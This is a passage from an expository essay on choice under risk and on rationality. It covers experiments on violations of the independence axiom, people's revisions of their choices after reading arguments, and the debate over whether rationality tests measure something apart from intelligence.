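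The same habit could produce Allais's pattern. She doesn't have to evaluate a certain million (A), but she does have to evaluate a 99 percent chance of winning something (A\*), so her doubt lowers only the value of A\*. In the second choice, she shifts the chances of 10 and 11 percent by almost the same amount, so she chooses the larger prize.

Doubt of this kind would also link ability to risk-taking, even if people of different ability had the same taste for risk. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues describe a hypothesis that less able people avoid risks because they do not trust themselves to evaluate them and fear making a foolish choice. Like the persistent errors of the Chinese schoolchildren, such mistakes would be hard to distinguish from a real dislike of risk.

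### Which violations are rarer among abler people

Dohmen and Gerasimou also estimated separately how ability was related to meeting each requirement of expected utility. Of their four kinds of reasoning question, the verbal ones were most clearly linked to consistency. The table shows how many people broke each requirement at least once in a round, and how much the risk of breaking it changed with one more correct answer out of four verbal questions.

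| Requirement | Broke it, first round | Broke it, last round | Change per extra verbal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never choose x over y in one menu and y over x in another | 60% | 31.5% | −13 points |
| Always take the safer, or always the riskier, of two gambles with equal averages | 36% | 26% | −6 points* |
| Independence | 32% | 25% | +1 point** |
| Never choose a dominated gamble | 7% | 3% | 0 points** |

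\* Weakly significant. \** Too small to distinguish from zero.

People with higher verbal ability contradicted themselves much less often, but they were no less likely to violate independence. Scores on the other three kinds of ability question didn't predict violations of independence either. Few people chose dominated gambles, so verbal ability could not reduce that error much, though people who were better at completing letter and number series made it slightly less often.

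The test of independence was weaker than the others because it used only one pair of menus. The first offered two gambles that both paid 12 on average, and the second offered a half chance of playing each. For verbal ability, the data fit anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points per extra answer to a rise of about 7. They rule out a link as strong as the one between verbal ability and direct contradictions, but not a modest one.

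The Dutch results partly agree, since education did not reduce violations in Allais's original problem. The violations most clearly linked to ability are direct contradictions, which random errors easily produce, and refusing good returns for short waits. The link between ability and aversion to small gambles is weaker. There is little evidence so far that more able people are more likely to obey the independence axiom when doing so requires more than choosing the option with the higher average payoff.

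## Slovic and Tversky's question: do people stand by their violations?

A person who breaks the independence axiom may be making a mistake or expressing a preference, and her first choices don't show which. One way to find out is to explain how those choices conflict with the axiom and let her choose again. If she changes them, she is treating the violation as a mistake. If she understands the argument for the axiom and still keeps them, they look more like a considered preference.

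The American statistician Leonard Savage included a close relative of independence, the sure-thing principle, in his theory of rational choice. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais tried out his choices on Savage, who violated that principle. Savage later wrote the gambles out as numbered lottery tickets and compared only the first 11. On those, he preferred the certain prize to a 10-in-11 chance of five times as much, so he kept A and switched from B\* to B. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote him as saying, "I have corrected an error."

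Allais did not change his choices. He agreed that a rational person ranks her options, uses known probabilities and never chooses a dominated gamble, but he saw no reason to add independence. In his view, a prudent person may value certainty, which only A offers. He also thought it wrong to judge some tickets in isolation from the rest, because the appeal of an 11 percent chance of a million depends on whether the other 89 tickets pay a million or nothing.

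The two men disagreed about whether a rational person would obey the axiom, though neither expected ordinary people to. Allais proposed to settle this by observing what rational people chose. He polled mainly decision theorists and students at the École des Mines, an elite engineering school. This method is weak because the researcher decides in advance who counts as rational.

### Executives and students

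Kenneth MacCrimmon was the first experimenter to let people reconsider. In 1968 he reported a study of 38 business executives who chose between gambles like Allais's. Each executive then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One followed the axiom and gave the argument for it, while the other violated it and cited the value of certainty. The executives said which answer they preferred and why, and repeated the exercise twice with small variations. MacCrimmon then interviewed each of them, and they moved towards the axiom as he did so.

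The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suspected that the interviews had persuaded people rather than informed them. In 1974 they replaced the interview with a written argument and a second round of hypothetical choices. Participants who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument against their choices, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's. Few people changed their choices, and 17 of the 29 participants chose Allais's pattern in the second round.

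Besides the interview, the two studies differed in how they described the gambles. MacCrimmon described the events that would determine each prize, which makes it easier to see that some events don't affect the comparison, while Slovic and Tversky gave only probabilities.

In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked 39 other people to read and rate both arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Allais, but the choices mostly followed the axiom. The people in the first experiment may therefore have kept their choices partly because they had already made them. Slovic and Tversky drew no firm conclusion.

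The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments, and published the results in 2024.

| First choices | People | Argument they read | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the axiom | 60 | Savage's | 32 (53%) |
| Satisfied the axiom | 87 | Allais's | 33 (38%) |

The arguments changed many people's choices, but the number of violations hardly changed, rising from 60 to 61. Some people would probably have switched without reading the arguments, since a person who answers at random changes sides half the time. But 31 of the 33 people who gave up the axiom ended with Allais's pattern. Random answers would not favour that pattern over its opposite, so his argument seems to have persuaded some of them.

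### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to judge their choices by rules they had accepted themselves, rather than by an experimenter's argument. They offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six axioms as rules they could adopt. Under the transitivity rule, for example, the computer would choose A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. If that decision came up for payment, the rule would choose for a participant who had adopted it, while a participant who hadn't would make the choice herself. They also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, to identify people who would accept any rule.

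The students then made 33 choices between gambles that had produced many violations in earlier experiments. Finally, the computer showed each student every conflict between her choices and the rules she had adopted. For each one, she could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was.

Between 82 and 90 percent of students adopted each axiom, while only 5 to 15 percent adopted each opposite. Adopting an axiom did not help them follow it. Students broke the axioms they had adopted 30 percent of the time and the ones they had not adopted 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what the students did about the conflicts.

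| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit it | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The evidence is strong for transitivity but weaker for independence, where students left almost half the conflicts unresolved.

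Students who left a conflict unresolved were not necessarily defending it, since they were just as likely to leave violations of stochastic dominance, which hardly anyone would defend. Some probably didn't understand the conflict, and others may have been tired. The share of conflicts that students left alone rose from 31 percent at the first opportunity to revise their choices under a given axiom to 40 percent at the last, though this increase could be due to chance.

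In a follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the independence axiom, with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit a rule they had adopted in 31 percent of conflicts, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. At least in this sample, people may have been following whichever rule they were shown.

### Later revision experiments

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the Ohio data one axiom at a time. They found that students were reliably more likely to correct their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires that someone who picks the fish from a menu of fish, chicken and beef also pick it when the beef is unavailable. They found no reliable difference for the separate independence axiom.

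They then tested the menu rule on 451 Americans. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of the rule, compared with 7 percent of their violations of the opposite rule. The result supports the menu rule, but people still left most of their violations of it unchanged.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it. They also suggest that people find independence and dominance hard to understand because both involve mixtures of gambles. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't tell that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it.

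Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the Ohio experiment was biased towards the axioms. The absurd opposites it offered alongside the axioms may have made them look better, and students who had declined a rule never had a chance to revise the choices that broke it. In a new experiment with 237 people in Bonn, they offered no opposites, called the rules "choice assistants" and let everyone reconsider all their choices. They also made it easy to see which prize a person would miss by choosing the other gamble, so that she could consider possible regret.

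Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, 70 percent were intentional. The intentional share was much lower among people who had adopted the rule at the start.

| Rule | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, those who first adopted the rule |
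|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Treat gambles with the same prizes and probabilities alike | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

Allais's choices break the part of independence called branch independence. Under this rule, if two gambles pay the same prize on some tickets, changing that prize must not change which gamble a person prefers. Only 40 percent of the Bonn participants adopted the rule at first, compared with 82 percent in Ohio.

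The word "intentional" overstates how deliberate some of these choices are. A person might decline a rule because she likes to decide for herself, then leave her choices alone because changing them is a nuisance. Herweg and colleagues would count her violation as intentional even if she had no reason for it. People kept their original decision about a rule in 90 percent of cases, so inertia may account for a good part of the result. The true share of considered violations is probably lower than the Bonn figures, but neither experiment can show how much lower.

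Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people about retirement investments in several ways that should have led to the same answer, then pointed out any inconsistencies without presenting a rule. On average, they revised their answers towards what independence requires. People may see the point of the axiom more easily in two descriptions of their own retirement than in an abstract rule about colored circles, like the one the Ohio students were shown.

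### Does understanding lead to acceptance?

Slovic and Tversky also suggested that people might accept an axiom more readily as they understand it better. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned this idea into a test of the axioms. They assume that people who understand a problem better are more likely to answer it correctly. More able people should understand it better on average, and reading arguments on both sides should improve anyone's understanding. If more able people follow an axiom more often, and people shift towards it after reading the arguments, that is evidence that the axiom is a good standard for choice. If the opposite happens, the theorists may have chosen the wrong standard, or people may have understood the problem differently.

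This test supports the ban on direct contradictions but gives little support to independence. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that people with higher verbal ability contradicted themselves much less often, and the revision experiments suggest that people want to correct such contradictions. In the same study, ability had no clear link with violations of independence, and Humphrey and Kruse found that explanation did not reduce the number of these violations.

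In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, more reflective people were actually less inclined to side with the independence axiom. Participants answered ten questions of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test. When their choices conflicted with the axiom, people with below-average scores changed their choices in 36 percent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 percent.

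Deference is one possible explanation. A person who doubts her own judgment may follow a rule without being convinced by it. One participant reported finding the conflicting choices the hardest to make and using the rule to settle them. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that a fast response can indicate a strong preference, but it would also be consistent with deference.

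Deference can distort the test in the other direction. Able people are more likely to have studied probability or economics, where they may have learned that expected utility is the right answer. Their agreement with the axiom would then reflect their teachers' opinion as much as their own understanding.

Pressure from the experimenter is a similar problem, most obvious in MacCrimmon's interviews. It is less likely to explain Humphrey and Kruse's results, because Savage's argument changed more minds than Allais's. If people had obeyed whatever they read, both arguments should have been equally effective. In another experiment, Kruse showed some people both arguments and others only the one against their choices, and the two groups switched equally often.

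Ability is also related to matters of taste, such as the choice of magazine in Frederick's data, so a link with ability supports an axiom only if there is independent reason to think that people who reject it have misunderstood something. The psychologist Jonathan Baron goes further and holds that philosophical argument alone should settle what counts as rational.

### Can a rational person break independence?

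Some philosophers defend preferences like Allais's. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to a gamble's worse outcomes, just as they can differ in how much they value money. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility theory is the special case in which r(p) = p.

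Suppose a woman uses r(p) = p², so that small chances of improvement count for little. Nothing has a utility of 0 for her, €1 million a utility of 1 and €5 million a utility of 2. She values Allais's four gambles as follows:

- A: 1
- A\*: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- B: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- B\*: 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200

She chooses A and B\*, as Allais did, but she never violates stochastic dominance, because increasing the chance of a better outcome always makes a gamble more valuable to her.

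The usual objection is that she will change her mind halfway through and end up worse off than if she had never traded, whichever ticket she has. Suppose she holds A\* and pays €1 to swap it for A. She then learns whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it is, A gives her €1 million for certain, while A\* gives her a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million, which she values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She pays another €1 to swap back, which leaves her with her original gamble and €2 less. If her ticket is among the other 89, she gets the million that A\* would have paid anyway, minus €1.

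She can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, or by sticking to her plan. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina defended a version of the second strategy, arguing that a person who cares about a gamble as a whole need not ignore the risks she has already run once part of it is over. Defenders of independence reply that outcomes that can no longer happen should not affect what she does next. The dispute about independence thus becomes one about whether past risks matter, and the experiments provide little evidence on that.

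Another defence is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after refusing a certain million may feel worse than winning nothing in the second choice, where that was likely anyway. If these count as different outcomes, someone who chooses A and B\* need not violate independence. But if any feeling can count as part of an outcome, no choice can violate the axiom.

These arguments could give an informed person good reasons to reject independence. They don't show that most people who violate it have such reasons, and many people in the experiments may simply have found the gambles confusing.

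### Changing an answer on purpose

People may also give different answers to the same question deliberately. In an experiment published in 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people some questions several times in a row and told them beforehand that they would. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question. Because the repetitions came one after another, people probably hadn't forgotten their earlier answers, and they had little time to learn anything new.

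They may have been hedging. If one of three answers is picked at random for payment, choosing gamble X twice and gamble Y once gives a two-thirds chance of playing X and a one-third chance of playing Y. Under expected utility theory, the value of this mixture is ⅔EU(X) + ⅓EU(Y), which cannot exceed the value of the better gamble. A person who strictly prefers the mixture to both gambles therefore violates the independence axiom.

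The revision experiments give conflicting evidence on how common this is. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules required a student who chose one gamble over another to do so every time, and 85 percent of students adopted it. Those students' choices broke the rule in 52 cases, and in 79 percent of these they changed their choices to fit it, which suggests that they had made mistakes. In an extra version of Herweg and colleagues' experiment, 112 people faced some identical choices twice. About 27 percent answered differently at least once, and 71 percent of the violations that could be classified were intentional.

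The difference may come from which people the economists counted. Someone who likes to vary her choices will probably decline a rule that forbids it, so the Ohio results on revision would exclude her. The Bonn figure includes her, but it comes from at most 30 people and may again count inertia as intention.

People can also learn by changing their answers, as Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants seemed to. Caliari's experiment suggests that more able people are more likely to vary their answers on purpose. If so, counting every change as an error will make ability look less closely related to consistency than it is.

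## Intelligent people who reason badly: the dysrationalia debate

Stanovich and West think intelligence tests miss a large part of what makes people reason well. Stanovich coined the word dysrationalia, by analogy with dyslexia, for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In *Rational and Irrational Thought*, published in Scientific American, he argues that people are surprised when clever people do foolish things because they assume that intelligence and rationality go together. Other psychologists reply that tests of rationality mostly measure intelligence.

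In this debate, rationality means more than coherent preferences. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) defines it as acting in ways that suit one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Psychologists usually measure it with heuristics-and-biases tasks, which are problems in the tradition of Kahneman and Tversky on which a mental shortcut tends to produce a particular wrong answer. Most of these tasks test logic or judgments of probability, not whether preferences are coherent.

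### Capacity, disposition and knowledge

Stanovich divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces quick, effortless responses. The algorithmic mind carries out slow, deliberate reasoning, and intelligence tests mainly measure how powerful it is. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, which determine whether she stops to question her first response.

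Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, involves all three. Suppose a woman reads that all living things need water and that roses need water, and is asked whether it follows that roses are living things. Her first response is yes, because she knows that roses are alive. To do better, she must notice that the question is about what follows from the two statements, which depends on her reflective mind. She must then use the computing power of her algorithmic mind to set aside what she knows about roses while she looks for something that needs water but isn't alive, such as mortar. She also needs to know that one such counterexample is enough to refute the argument.

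A person can fail at any of these points, and greater computing power helps with only one. Stanovich calls people cognitive misers when they settle for the first response. He uses the psychologist David Perkins's word "mindware" for the rules and methods they need to have learned.

People taking intelligence tests are told to do their best, so their scores show what they can do rather than what they usually do. The two can differ widely. In 1988 Paul Sackett and his co-authors reported that supermarket cashiers' top speed predicted their normal speed very poorly.

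One of Stanovich's favourite problems suggests that something similar happens in reasoning. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 percent of people say they cannot tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people can work this out when "cannot be determined" is not one of the options, so they have the cognitive ability to solve it. Stanovich reports that the tendency to check both possibilities without prompting correlates only weakly with intelligence.

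Other problems depend on knowledge. Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others test positive, so the chance that a person who tests positive has the virus is about 1 in 51, or 2 percent. When asked for this chance, people most often answer 95 percent. An intelligent person can easily finish school without learning to work it out correctly.

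### How often abler people avoid the errors

According to Stanovich and West, intelligence has a correlation of about 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on many tasks that test reasoning about probability and scientific evidence. At a correlation of 0.30, if both abilities follow a bell curve, about four in ten people of above-average intelligence will be below average on the task. Stanovich and West add that the two abilities can still differ greatly after the correlation is corrected for unreliable tests and narrow samples.

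In 2000 they also used correlations to argue that these errors are not just momentary lapses. If everyone knew the right method and occasionally slipped, a person's errors on one task would not predict her errors on another. But in two studies, scores on eight quite different tasks correlated with one another at around 0.25 to 0.40.

This argument rules out only random lapses that everyone makes equally often. If some people are more careless than others, they will do worse on every task, so scores on different tasks will be correlated even though each mistake is random. The fact that so many people give the same wrong answer, as they do to the problem about Jack and Anne, is better evidence against random lapses.

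### Seeing one version or both

Some biases seem almost unrelated to intelligence, but this depends on how researchers test for them. One is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist activist. Many then say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

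Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, showed each person both statements in a conjunction problem. Scores on seven such problems correlated at 0.39 with scores on Raven's matrices. In experiments where a different group judges each statement, Stanovich and West report that conjunction effects are "quite independent of intelligence". They say the same of framing effects, anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out).

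Stanovich's model offers an explanation. If a woman reads both that 90 percent of patients survive an operation and that 10 percent die, she can see that she should give the same answer to both. More able people find it easier to notice this and work out the answer. If she reads only one version, nothing prompts her to translate it into the other, however able she is.

When each person sees only one version of a problem, researchers can't measure any individual's bias, so they must compare the size of the wording effect in higher-ability and lower-ability groups. Suppose 80 percent of higher-ability people accept an operation when they read about survival and 60 percent when they read about deaths, while the figures for lower-ability people are 75 and 55 percent. Higher-ability people accept slightly more often, but the wording changes the acceptance rate by 20 points in both groups.

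Such comparisons need large samples. With 100 people reading each version in each ability group, the difference between the two framing effects has a margin of error of about 18 points. A study of that size could easily miss the difference between a 14-point framing effect among more able people and a 28-point effect among the rest. In addition, many participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. The true correlations may therefore be modest rather than zero.

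The results still matter for experiments on preference coherence. In everyday life, people usually see only one version of a choice. An able person may answer consistently when an experimenter shows her both versions, yet be swayed as easily as anyone else when she sees only one.

### Judging evidence from one's own side

Stanovich and West make their strongest claim about myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions or group. They describe it as "virtually independent of intelligence" among university students.

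In one of their experiments, Americans read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. In this group, 78.4 percent supported banning its sale in the United States, and 73.7 percent supported banning it from American streets. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and had to say whether Germany should ban it. In that group, 51.4 percent supported banning its sale, and 39.2 percent supported banning it from German streets.

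Part of this gap might be reasonable, because someone who has driven a Ford Explorer for years has some reason to doubt the statistic, but no such reason to doubt it for an unnamed German car. That would not explain why people with higher cognitive ability generally show as much of the bias as others, unless they have as much reason for doubt.

### The reflection puzzles as a predictor

If disposition matters as much as Stanovich thinks, a test of it should predict errors that an intelligence test does not. In 2011 Maggie Toplak, West and Stanovich tested this prediction with Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). They gave 346 people, nearly all undergraduates, the CRT's three puzzles, 15 heuristics-and-biases problems and five logic problems like the one about roses. The participants also took tests of vocabulary, matrix reasoning and working memory, and filled in questionnaires on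 open-mindedness, superstition and concern for the future.

Reflection had the highest correlation with the combined score on the bias and logic problems, at 0.49, compared with 0.47 for intelligence and working memory together. The table shows how much of the variance in the combined score each measure explained.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| CRT only | 10.8% |
| Intelligence and working memory only | 7.4% |
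| Questionnaires only | 1.6% |
| Shared by two or more of these | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 64.4% |

Toplak and her co-authors concluded that the puzzles measure miserly thinking directly. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, and researchers record whether people give it, rather than relying on people's own descriptions of how they think, as they do with questionnaires.

A single general ability could explain the figures more simply. The puzzles correlated at 0.40 with intelligence and working memory. General ability would produce all three correlations if it correlated at 0.65 with the puzzles, 0.62 with the intelligence and memory tests and 0.76 with the combined score. The puzzles would then improve the prediction only because two imperfect measures of an ability are better than one. But the intelligence and memory tests would share only 38 percent of their variance with general ability,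 which is low for three tests combined, since a single test typically shares 40 to 50 percent.

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues, including Frederick and Kahneman, compared the reflection puzzles with ordinary mathematics problems. They worked as an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. A set of eight reflection puzzles predicted other results better than eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. The puzzles are therefore unlikely to measure only mathematical skill, though they might still measure general intelligence better than mathematics problems do.

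### Ten ability tests and four rationality tests

Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta, about half of whom had never attended college. Participants took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality. The rationality tests included Linda problems, diagnosis problems like the one about the virus, and problems that asked whether a member of a group was a man or a woman when the person's description clashed with the group's make-up, such as 996 women and 4 men.

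The fourth test was the four-card task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the cards show A, D, 4 and 7. The person must choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only an A with an odd number on its other side would break the rule. Most people choose the 4, which can't show that the rule is false. On average, people solved fewer than one of ten such problems.

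The psychologists then estimated the correlation between what the rationality tests had in common and what the ability tests had in common, a method that removes much of the measurement error. The correlation was 0.54, so the two shared 29 percent of their variance. A model in which the two were identical fitted the data much worse.

This looks much stronger than the 0.20 to 0.35 that Stanovich and West report, but unreliable tests explain much of the difference. The Linda problems had a reliability of 0.69 and the matrices 0.81, so correcting for this raises their correlation from 0.39 to 0.52. The two sets of results are compatible, and Burgoyne and colleagues agree with Stanovich that rationality tests measure something that other ability tests miss. Scores on the rationality tests remained related to one another even after they accounted for general intelligence.

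But their measure of rationality was narrow. It accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the Linda problems but only 11 percent in the four-card task, so it mainly reflected reasoning about probability. The remaining relationship between the tests could come from knowledge of probability or from similarities in how the questions were posed. In two studies, Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2021), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found only a weak common factor, and skill with numbers and open-minded thinking explained most of it.

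On the diagnosis problems, unlike the other three tests, abler people's answers were further from the correct ones, so Burgoyne and colleagues left these problems out of the measure. The scoring may explain this result. In one problem, the correct answer was 67 percent, but someone who used the test's accuracy and overlooked the rarity of the disease would answer 99.5 percent. Someone who understood nothing and guessed 50 percent would be closer. If the scoring is the explanation, leaving out the problems was reasonable, but if abler people really do reason worse about diagnoses, 0.54 is too high.

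Burgoyne and colleagues also question whether resisting a first response is a disposition. In one of their attention tests, a flashing asterisk drew people's eyes to one side of the screen while they had to identify a letter on the other. Reasoning ability correlated with rationality at 0.56, but at only 0.32 after the researchers accounted for attention. Some people may give the tempting answer because they have trouble suppressing it, rather than because they don't care to check. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and colleagues in which people with higher cognitive ability gave correct intuitive answers more often, so they had less to override. Stanovich attributes this to practice that has made good methods automatic.

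### Bates's twin study

The psychologist Timothy Bates makes the opposing case in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*. He compared three models, in which cognitive reflection was separate from general intelligence, overlapped with it, or was part of it, and found that the last fitted best.

*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes Bates's analysis of data on 1,570 Australian twins who had taken reflection puzzles and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a trait on which identical twins are more alike is probably partly genetic. Both reflection and intelligence were strongly heritable, and much of the overlap between them was genetic. Adding a separate factor for reflection did not improve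 the model, and Bates called the puzzles "a great little IQ test".

The online discussion *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability* gives the puzzles' correlation with the general factor as 0.70, so the two share 49 percent of their variance. The rest comes from chance and anything that only the puzzles measure. General ability explains 70 percent of the lasting differences in puzzle scores if the puzzles' reliability is 0.7, and about 82 percent if it is 0.6.

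One contributor also reads 0.93 as the genetic correlation between reflection and general intelligence, but it more likely describes the influence of genes on general intelligence, since its square and the square of the environmental figure, 0.37, add up to about 1. If so, genes account for about 86 percent of the differences between people in general intelligence, and the figure does not measure how far reflection overlaps with it.

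High heritability does not show that reflection is an ability rather than a disposition. According to the Templeton Foundation, which funded Stanovich and West's work on a rationality test, Stanovich thinks that open-minded thinking may resemble a heritable personality trait and that training can still change such traits. Fletcher, Marks and colleagues (2014), in *Heritability of Preferred Thinking Styles and a Genetic Link to Working Memory*, studied people's preference for analytical thinking rather than their success on puzzles. Their twin data suggested that genes explained about 34 percent of the differences in this preference and 60 percent of its link with working memory, which suggests that a disposition can share genes with a distinct ability.

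Reflection puzzles alone cannot settle the wider question. Bates did not test framing, anchoring or myside bias, which Stanovich and West consider the biases least related to intelligence. They also hold that no single kind of question can measure rationality, because rationality combines several habits of thought with several kinds of knowledge. But Bates's result is a problem for them, because Toplak, West and Stanovich had presented the same puzzles as an especially good measure of miserly thinking. If the puzzles mostly measure intelligence, evidence for a disposition separate from intelligence has to come from other tasks.

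### What reflection changes

Even if reflective people reason better, they may use the same cognitive processes as everyone else. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) examined this with 249 people in Cologne, who together made 61,604 choices between pairs of stocks. For each pair, they saw four predictions and how often each source was right, for example 78 times out of 100. Probability theory gives a correct choice in each case, and the task contained no tempting wrong answer.

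People who solved more of seven reflection puzzles chose correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.32. After the psychologists controlled for intelligence, age and sex, this link shrank by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero. Scores on the puzzles and the intelligence test correlated at 0.62. Each had a reliability of 0.70, so correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about 0.89, which supports Bates's view of the puzzles.

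More reflective people did not take longer to choose, and they were no less likely to use shortcuts such as following only the most accurate source. A model in which people combine all the predictions into one coherent picture described everyone's choices best. It matched 84 percent of choices among people who solved none of the puzzles and 91 percent among those who solved all seven. More reflective people seemed to follow the same process as others but make fewer mistakes. The psychologists describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and only seven people solved none of the puzzles.

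The same people also completed two price lists. Those who solved more puzzles were more likely to answer without switching back and forth (a correlation of 0.32), as were those with higher intelligence (0.30). Neither risk aversion nor loss aversion was related to reflection. This differs from Frederick's results but fits the Danish finding that ability is more clearly linked to mistakes than to taste for risk.

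The Cologne data also offer some support for Stanovich. People who took longer over the stocks chose correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.40, and time still predicted success after the psychologists accounted for intelligence and reflection. Taking care may therefore contribute separately to good decisions, but the puzzles did not measure it.

### What divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about which tasks count as tests of rationality. The table shows how strongly different measures correlate with intelligence. The last column is an estimate that assumes both traits follow a bell curve.

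| Measure of rationality | Correlation with intelligence | Of people above average in intelligence, share below average in rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Myside bias | about 0 | about 50% |
| Single reasoning tasks, Stanovich and West | 0.20 to 0.35 | 44% to 39% |
| Three tests, corrected for error, Burgoyne and colleagues | 0.54 | 32% |
| Reflection puzzles, Bates | 0.70 | 25% |

Adding up scores from several tasks also raises the correlation with intelligence, because chance errors partly cancel out. If 20 tasks each correlate at 0.30 with intelligence and at 0.20 with one another, their total score will correlate with intelligence at about 0.61. Burgoyne and colleagues report that Stanovich's own 20-part test of rational thinking correlated at 0.695 with a short test of verbal ability. Stanovich can therefore correctly say that intelligence is a poor guide to whether a person will avoid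 a particular error, and Bates that it is a good guide to the person's overall performance on many such tests.

The two sides also use different standards for deciding whether two abilities are distinct. Burgoyne and colleagues treated rationality as distinct from intelligence because the correlation between them was clearly below 1. By that standard, reasoning ability and attention were also distinct in their data, although they correlated at 0.83. Scores on vocabulary and matrix tests are also far from perfectly correlated, yet psychologists count both as tests of general intelligence. Bates instead would have treated rationality as distinct only if adding a separate factor for it improved his model, which is hard to show with one short test.

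There is no set correlation above which two abilities count as one. For predicting decisions, it matters more whether a rationality test adds useful information that an intelligence score doesn't provide. The reflection puzzles added such information for the problems that Toplak and her co-authors set, but those problems were also pencil-and-paper tasks. Burgoyne and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2007 study of decision-making competence, in which people's scores predicted bad outcomes in their lives even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

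## Numeracy and tests of decision-making competence

The 2007 study introduced the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC), a set of tests by the decision researchers Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff. It measures how well people follow principles that theories of rational choice recommend. The researchers gave it to 360 adults in Pittsburgh, aged 18 to 88, whom they recruited through social-service and other community organizations.

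In one part of a test of decision-making competence, people apply a stated rule to a table of DVD players that all cost $369. In an example from Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff's *Decision-Making Competence* (2020), Lisa wants the player with the highest average rating across its features. Participants see the ratings but not the averages.

| Player | Picture | Sound | Programming | Brand reliability | Average |
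|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.75 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.50 |

The answer is E. Another part tests whether people ignore sunk costs, meaning money they cannot get back. Suppose a woman is paying for a $200 ring in instalments. She has paid $100 when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. The first shop will not refund her, but she should still switch, because she will pay $90 more instead of $100 more.

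Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, give the reliability of each part in the Pittsburgh sample.

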